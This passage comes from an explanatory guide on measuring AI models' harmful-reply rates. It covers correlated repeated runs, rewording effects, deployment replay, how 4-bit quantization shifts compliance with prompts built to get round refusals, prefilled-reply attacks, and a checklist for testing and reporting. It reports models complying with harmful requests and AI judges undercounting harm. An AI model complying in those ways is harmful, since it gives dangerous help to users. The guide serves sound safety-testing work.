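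$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

Independent attempts would have a variance of $s(1-s)/n$. The $n$ attempts are therefore worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. At $r = 0.1$, ten attempts are worth 5.3 independent ones, 100 are worth 9.2 and 1,000 are worth 9.9. The value never exceeds $1/r$, which is ten. With this correlation, 100 prompts run ten times each are worth about 526 independent runs, while 1,000 different prompts are worth 1,000.

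The correlation arises because some prompts are harder than others, so a model that fails on a prompt once is more likely to fail on it again. Repeated runs give a good estimate of the failure rate on that prompt but add little to an estimate of the average over all prompts. Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 in the MATH and GSM8K results from Brown and colleagues, so 10,000 samples of one problem were worth only about two independent samples for estimating a model's average accuracy.

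The $3/n$ rule also fails if the tester counts repeats of the same prompt as independent runs. Suppose the model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Running 30 prompts ten times each gives 300 runs, but the test has a 74% chance of missing the problem. With 300 different prompts, that chance is only 5%.

Small changes in wording can also affect how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests without trying to get around refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

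Prompts from real use are the best guide to average behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with a new model in place of the old one. The estimated rates of unwanted behaviour typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5, though a few were off by much more. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so the company still uses adversarial tests to look for rarer failures.

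### Comparing two versions of a system

When a system changes, some prompts will get different results by chance. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with compressed copies, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. In one test, the 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so no model's overall rate of harmful replies moved by more than 1.2 percentage points.

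The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 prompts designed to get round refusals, compared with 45.0% for the original. Of the 67 prompts with a different result, 54 changed from compliance to refusal and 13 from refusal to compliance. Chance alone would split them about evenly, so the copy did behave differently. But the 4-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 3B was more likely than its original to continue a harmful reply when the reply's first words were already in place.

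Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit copies of seven of nine models were no easier to attack than the originals, but the attack success rate for SmolLM3-3B rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. A tester therefore can't assume that a compressed copy is as safe as the original, or that any change will be for the worse.

### A checklist for testing and reporting

1. Test at the settings used in deployment. These include the model version, temperature, trimming rule, reasoning effort, instructions, tools and any method that protects refusals. OpenAI traced much of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.
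2. Try many different prompts first, then repeat the ones where a failure would do the most harm. Spread the repeats over time, because *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) warns that temporary conditions on the server can make runs less independent.
3. Report the settings, the number of prompts, the runs per prompt and the number of failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that one developer's near-zero result came from repeated runs of one task, while another's counted tasks with 30 attempts each. A reported rate of 0% without a count could mean almost anything.
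4. Give the average, the worst case and the all-runs figure. For example, a report on 1,000 prompts with 20 runs each might state that 0.4% of replies were harmful, that the worst prompt got 12 harmful replies, and that 97% of prompts got none. The average alone would hide the worst prompt.
5. Test the checker as well as the model. Have people label a sample of outputs, including ones the checker passed, to measure false acceptances, and run the checker twice on identical outputs. In one of Kaya's tests, an AI judge found harm in 21% of Qwen's replies, while human labels put the figure at 38%. Much of the gap came from replies that the test had cut short.
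6. Retest when the provider changes the model, its precision or the sampling settings, including the defaults. Use the same prompts as before and compare the overall rates. Also run the old version twice, if it is still available, to see how much the results change by chance.
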